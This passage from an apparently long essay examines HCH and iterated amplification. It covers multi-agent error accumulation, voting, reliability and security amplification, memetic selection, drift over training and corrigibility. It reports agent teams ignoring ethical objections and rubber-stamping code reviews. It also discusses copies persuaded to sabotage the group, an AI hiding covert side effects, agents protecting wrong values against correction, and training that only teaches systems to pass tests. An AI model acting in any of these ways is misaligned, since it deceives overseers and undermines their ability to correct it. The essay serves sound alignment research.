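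The transcripts fit Wentworth's account of interfaces well. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, simply did them. Rules tended to get lost when nobody wrote them into a subtask. When agents did object, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

In one task, a bank wanted 25% more profit from its lending, and its most profitable customers included poor and minority borrowers who took longer to repay. A single agent refused to target them and suggested fairer products. Its answer scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team of agents proposed looking for customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000. Some of the agents raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding a step in which the bank would document its business reasons for regulators. That proposal scored 5.5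 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

Communication failed more plainly in the news task. One agent wrote in the documentation that the system should minimize misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be false first. That order would suit fact-checkers, so the second agent may have misunderstood the ranking's purpose. Neither could see the other's work. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's. Coding agents also had to approve each other's work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve it without comparing it with their own. Joe's plan to spend 99% of the effort on checking would need better checks than these.

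A newer model did much better on some tasks. This table gives the difference in ethics scores between single agents and teams, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap nearly closed in consulting and sepsis treatment, though Opus 4.5 teams still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores on two of the consulting tasks. In the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. When Shen and colleagues varied the size of the software teams, ethics scores fell as the number of agents rose from one to eight.

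OpenAI's GPT models mostly didn't show this gap. With GPT-4.1, single agents and teams both had low ethics scores. With GPT-5-mini, single agents were often better at the business goals, because team members failed to send emails or format them correctly. The researchers also graded GPT models against OpenAI's own published guidelines, and found differences on only some tasks. So teams don't always behave worse than their members, though when single agents already score low, teams have little room to score lower.

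These teams were very different from HCH. They had at most 16 members, with different roles, and the researchers chose tasks in which the rules conflicted with the client's goal. The researchers tried 90 arrangements of the consulting firm, and the structure made little difference to the gap, but none of the teams had a protocol as sophisticated as the one Shah has in mind. In HCH, the Hugh who receives the original question also writes the final answer, so he can apply a rule that his helpers forgot, as long as he can tell from their reports that it matters. Teams running on Opus 4.1 also usually did better than single agents on the goals clients had written down, as Shah expects small teams to do.

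## Do errors grow as answers move up the tree and training repeats?

Errors grow with every level unless the copies can catch them. Accidental slips are fairly easy to catch, because several copies can answer the same question and compare their answers. Mistakes that every copy of Hugh would make, or bad arguments that every copy would find convincing, are much harder to catch. Training adds its own errors, since each new model imitates the last group imperfectly. Christiano hoped that the models would help people correct small deviations before they added up, but critics doubt this would work once the models became powerful.

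### Losses at each level

Long before anyone proposed HCH, *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) argued that control loss limits how large firms can grow. In its model, each subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of what the superior intends. Instructions in a firm with *n* levels pass through *n* − 1 handoffs, so *a*ⁿ⁻¹ of the original intent reaches the bottom. If each handoff preserves 90% of the intent, a firm with eight levels retains 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

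Williamson thought this loss would exist "even if the objectives are perfectly consonant", so the shared goals that Wei Dai emphasized might reduce it but wouldn't remove it. The evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people redrew an owl, each working from the previous sketch, and the final drawing was a recognizable cat. People in these chains often believed they had left out only unimportant details.

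The formula assumes that nobody further down corrects errors made higher up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) defend that assumption in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. They reject a rival model in which good monitoring lets firms grow indefinitely without losing efficiency, arguing that monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than its original. That is true when one message passes along one chain, but several people who receive the message separately can compare versions and often reconstruct the original. HCH has as many people as it needs to do this.

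Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimated similar losses for AI agents from records of their work. When a research agent's search returned a single result, the agent mentioned or used it in its next turn 57% of the time, which Rong He takes as the share of findings that survive one summary. Records of 1,012 jobs by teams of agents suggested that about one in sixteen instructions between agents went off target. Together, these figures imply that a two-tier team keeps 54% of the findings a single agent would keep, and a four-tier team keeps 15%. By the same arithmetic, cousin_it's ten-level tree would keep about 0.4%.

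These figures probably exaggerate the loss. They count useless search results as lost, though an agent should ignore them. Similarly, a copy of Hugh who proves a lemma needn't report his failed attempts. The model also treats a misdirected agent's work as worthless, though some of it can usually be used. The estimate for briefs depends mostly on one system.

Rong He gives two reasons why extra tiers can still be worthwhile. First, the agent at the top keeps everything it reads, including mistakes, for the whole job, whereas a helper's memory disappears when the helper finishes. With 10,000 findings, a single agent reads all of them, but an agent above one tier of helpers reads only 100 summaries. Second, shorter memories are cheaper to process, so two tiers deliver more than one agent for the same money once there are about 403 findings. Even so, the best number of tiers in this model is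 small, two or three for typical jobs and six for ten billion findings. HCH needs more tiers because Hugh can't read much in the one day he has.

### Three copies are better than one, if they make different mistakes

Suppose a tree has Hugh at the top and three levels below him, and every copy above the bottom level asks ten questions, for a total of 1,111 copies. Suppose also that each copy independently has a 0.1% chance of making an error, and that any error ruins the final answer, much as one wrong line did in Ought's 41-person chain. The tree then fails with probability 1 − 0.999¹¹¹¹, or 67%.

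If three copies answer each question and the majority answer is used, that answer is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. The whole tree then fails only 0.3% of the time. This takes three times the labor if the voters share the answers to their subquestions. With nine voters per question, even cousin_it's tree of 1.1 billion would fail only about 0.014% of the time.

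But copies of Hugh are likely to make the same mistakes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a mathematical model of teams of AI agents in which voters succeed or fail together a share ρ of the time and independently otherwise. If one voter's error rate is ε, the vote's error rate can't fall below ρε, however many vote. The table applies this to the tree of 1,111, with ρ at 10%.

| Who answers each question | Chance that the tree fails |
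|---|---|
| One copy | 67% |
| Three copies with independent errors | 0.3% |
| Three copies that share a fate 10% of the time | 11% |
| Any number of copies that share a fate 10% of the time | At least 10.5% |

Shared errors are common even among different AI models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Comparing voting with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since someone has to know which model is best. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so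 better models may not solve the problem.

In HCH, three exact copies of Hugh that start in the same state and read the same words may give exactly the same answer, in which case a vote adds nothing. For a vote to help, something has to make the copies think differently, such as rewording the question. A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that voting makes things worse on questions that a copy usually gets wrong. If each copy is independently wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

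### A million steps without an error

Voting worked very well in an experiment with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, single language models had failed with more than about six disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting with a small model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

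Their system, MAKER, gave every move to a new agent. The agent saw the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the new positions. More agents answered the same question until one answer was three votes ahead. If each agent is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, then a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

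1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each agent is wrong once in 1,000 times, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes leaves about one error per billion steps. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

Meyerson and colleagues also had to deal with shared errors. Some steps were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Very long or badly formatted answers were more likely to come from confused reasoning, so the system discarded them instead of trying to repair them. Discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two agents were both wrong.

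So splitting a task into a million pieces doesn't have to produce many errors. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the steps, and each step had one right answer that agents could match exactly. Hugh has to find the steps himself. The researchers left that mostly to future work, though they got promising early results from a version that split large multiplication problems by itself.

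### When there is no single right answer

Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016, partly because ordinary voting doesn't suit open-ended questions. He worried more about a copy that stops trying to help than about simple mistakes. He later gave the example of a version of himself who, one day in a million, feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn.

In his scheme, three copies talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the most popular. If each copy has a small chance ε of having gone bad, the chance that two have is about 3ε², so the main danger is a single bad copy, which has a probability of about 3ε. If the group then chose among the three proposals at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time. Its overall chance of failure would be about ε, the same as for one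 copy. But if the good copies can recognize good proposals even slightly better than chance, the group is more reliable than its members, and groups of groups may be more reliable still.

The copies with good answers need to agree on one to reduce the error rate. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. Three copies will usually give three different answers. If those with good answers can't settle on one, the error rate can't fall below 1%.

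Long projects are harder because each copy may have a different plan in mind, so choosing one copy's first move commits the group to that copy's plan. If that copy later goes bad, the others don't know how to continue. Christiano thought they would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could carry on. They would also need roughly equal abilities, because a bad copy that was much smarter than the others could slip in errors they wouldn't notice. Discussing proposals also uses up part of Hugh's one day.

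Delegating makes a group more capable but less reliable, while checking restores reliability but loses some capability, so each cycle of the two must produce a net gain in both. This is easier when copies rarely fail to begin with. If each copy fails 0.1% of the time and a group needs all ten of its copies to succeed, the group fails about 1% of the time, and a majority of three such groups fails about 0.03% of the time. If each copy fails 5% of the time, the group fails about 40% of the time and the majority about 35%. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that the gains would exceed the losses. If they didn't, he said, cascading failures could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

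### Messages that spread because they persuade

Memetic selection is a danger even if every copy is honest. In Wentworth's example, a copy far down the tree ignores his assignment and reports that "the top-level question asker urgently needs to know X!", followed by an argument. If the argument is persuasive, the copy above passes it on, whether or not it is true. In a large enough tree, many such messages start upward. If one copy in a million at the bottom of cousin_it's tree wrote one, there would be 1,000 of them. Copies who receive more than one have to choose between them, so the message that reaches the top may have been more persuasive than an enormous number of others.

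Good intentions don't prevent this, because the copies select the messages without meaning to. Wentworth also expects people to reflexively play down evidence against their own answers, which would help those answers spread. Identical copies make this worse in one respect, because an argument that fools Hugh at one level will probably fool him at the next. But a copy who asked for a lemma and received an urgent warning would notice the mismatch, though he would be less suspicious of a subtly wrong proof.

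Hubinger hoped that the people running the system could prevent memetic selection, since they choose the humans in the tree and can control what those humans do. Wentworth agreed that copies of himself would watch for it and didn't think it would cripple them. He wasn't confident, though, and was much more pessimistic about most other people. Shah accepted that it could become a major problem but knew of no good real-world evidence that it is enough to make teams useless.

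Another commenter suggested putting the humans in a science lab, where they could test many of their subquestions by experiment. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about that setup. Experiments can expose a false claim even when it is persuasive. They are less useful for questions about what people ought to want, and Wentworth warned that copies might avoid tests they expected their answers to fail.

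### Arguments that corrupt every copy

Some inputs might reliably turn a helpful person into an unhelpful one. Christiano calls such inputs attacks, and gives the example of a clever argument that convinces a copy to sabotage the group. Showing the argument to ten copies wouldn't help, because it would convince all of them. He proposes security amplification, which means organizing copies so that the group is harder to attack than any one of them.

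The idea is to split a dangerous input into pieces so simple that none can corrupt the person who reads it. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability of getting Q from a certain process for making up questions at random. Rare questions are complex. If the simplest attack is more complex than the simplest pieces the group needs, the copies can work only with safe pieces. Christiano thought ten people could write about two million test questions in a year, and that with some effort to find the most dangerous ones, researchers could check the equivalent of 100 million. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contained no attack, but not 10³⁰.

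The drawback is that the group loses abilities that depend on seeing the whole input. No translator would be allowed to read a complete French sentence, so the translations would get worse. Eventually the group might not know French at all and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano thought this might be acceptable if the group could still learn to use dictionaries and other outside information well.

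Security amplification also conflicts with what Wentworth thinks good delegation requires. Christiano's calculation works if a copy can't easily guess the larger question from his own part. If a question has 16 parts, for example, no copy who reads one part should be able to guess the whole question with a probability above 1 in 32. So security amplification would deliberately keep context from the copies working on each part.

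Splitting a question also doesn't guarantee a safe combined answer. In Christiano's example, a group asks what the user wants, and then what behavior is best by those values. Both questions seem innocent, but the group may pursue its own mistaken account of the user's wishes instead of letting the user correct it. He thought the humans would need to understand which kinds of optimization cause this, and that common sense wouldn't be enough.

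### Drift over rounds of training

Within one tree, Hugh's intent gets less clear as copies pass assignments down, but the next question starts with unchanged copies. Drift over training rounds lasts longer, because each model learns from groups of copies of the previous model. If every round preserved 99% of the original person's intent and nobody repaired the loss, 100 rounds would leave 37%. This drift doesn't occur in ideal HCH, because every copy is exact. In iterated amplification, a real human takes part in each round and can catch some of the errors, so they needn't accumulate this way.

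Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged the scheme in 2018. He began with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese follows rules for producing Chinese sentences. The room as a whole might understand Chinese, but the person inside couldn't use it to order the meal they wanted. Similarly, Yudkowsky said, good people who each carry out one step of a computation can't make the computation good if none of them understands what it is doing. Christiano replied that systems become misaligned only through some harmful kind of optimization, so he wanted to start with weak agents that don't optimize in this way and combine them without introducing it. He agreed that even aligned agents could introduce it by mistake.

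Yudkowsky liked the idea of exact imitation, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. He contrasted it with training an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program works, but much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as secretly send phone signals. An exact imitation of a decent programmer wouldn't add the signals. But he worried about how quickly this protection would disappear as the imitation got worse. A model just like Christiano but five IQ points lower would probably be fine, whereas one that people merely couldn't distinguish from a human might do anything harmful that people can't detect.

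He also thought that accurate imitation would require a dangerously capable system. A program that beats the 19th-century Go master Shusaku is easier to build than one whose games a scholar can't tell from his. Developers would therefore need to control a very powerful AI before they had finished making the safe one.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible, but said his approach didn't depend on it. He wanted a smarter overseer to inspect a weaker model's reasoning and spot hidden side effects. Researchers would also look for situations where the model was likely to behave very badly. He expected imperfect models to "mess up all over the place", but hoped to ensure that their mistakes made them less competent without making them work against people. If either kind of check proved impossible, he said, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. Because he was relying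 on these checks, having an ideal Hugh who is trustworthy isn't enough to make a trained model safe.

Christiano had another reason to expect that small errors wouldn't build up. In 2017 he argued that a corrigible agent, meaning one that helps people correct it, doesn't need to know exactly what they want. Even if it is wrong about some of their preferences, it knows they would want those mistakes fixed, so it will help them correct it and build a better successor. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong version of their values would have reason to protect that version. He therefore imagined a broad "basin of attraction" around corrigibility, where small deviations tend to shrink, but acknowledged that a large enough deviation could still push an agent out.

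*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay from December 2025, accepts that developers can fix the problems they see but argues that they will run out of visible problems too soon. It compares them to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake, although it must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can fix every leak they find, and the ship may still sink. For AI, the equivalent of the storm comes when a system has done years of research, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. A corrigible system would report the flaws it knew about, but it may not know how it would change under those conditions either. Training away bad behavior might also teach the system only to pass the tests.

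The essay concludes that this approach is nearly certain to fail. The author reached that estimate by imagining flaws that could escape testing, and admits that this method could exaggerate the danger. But Christiano's argument is also weakest here, because he mostly sets aside how well an agent would predict its overseer's wishes in situations unlike its training.
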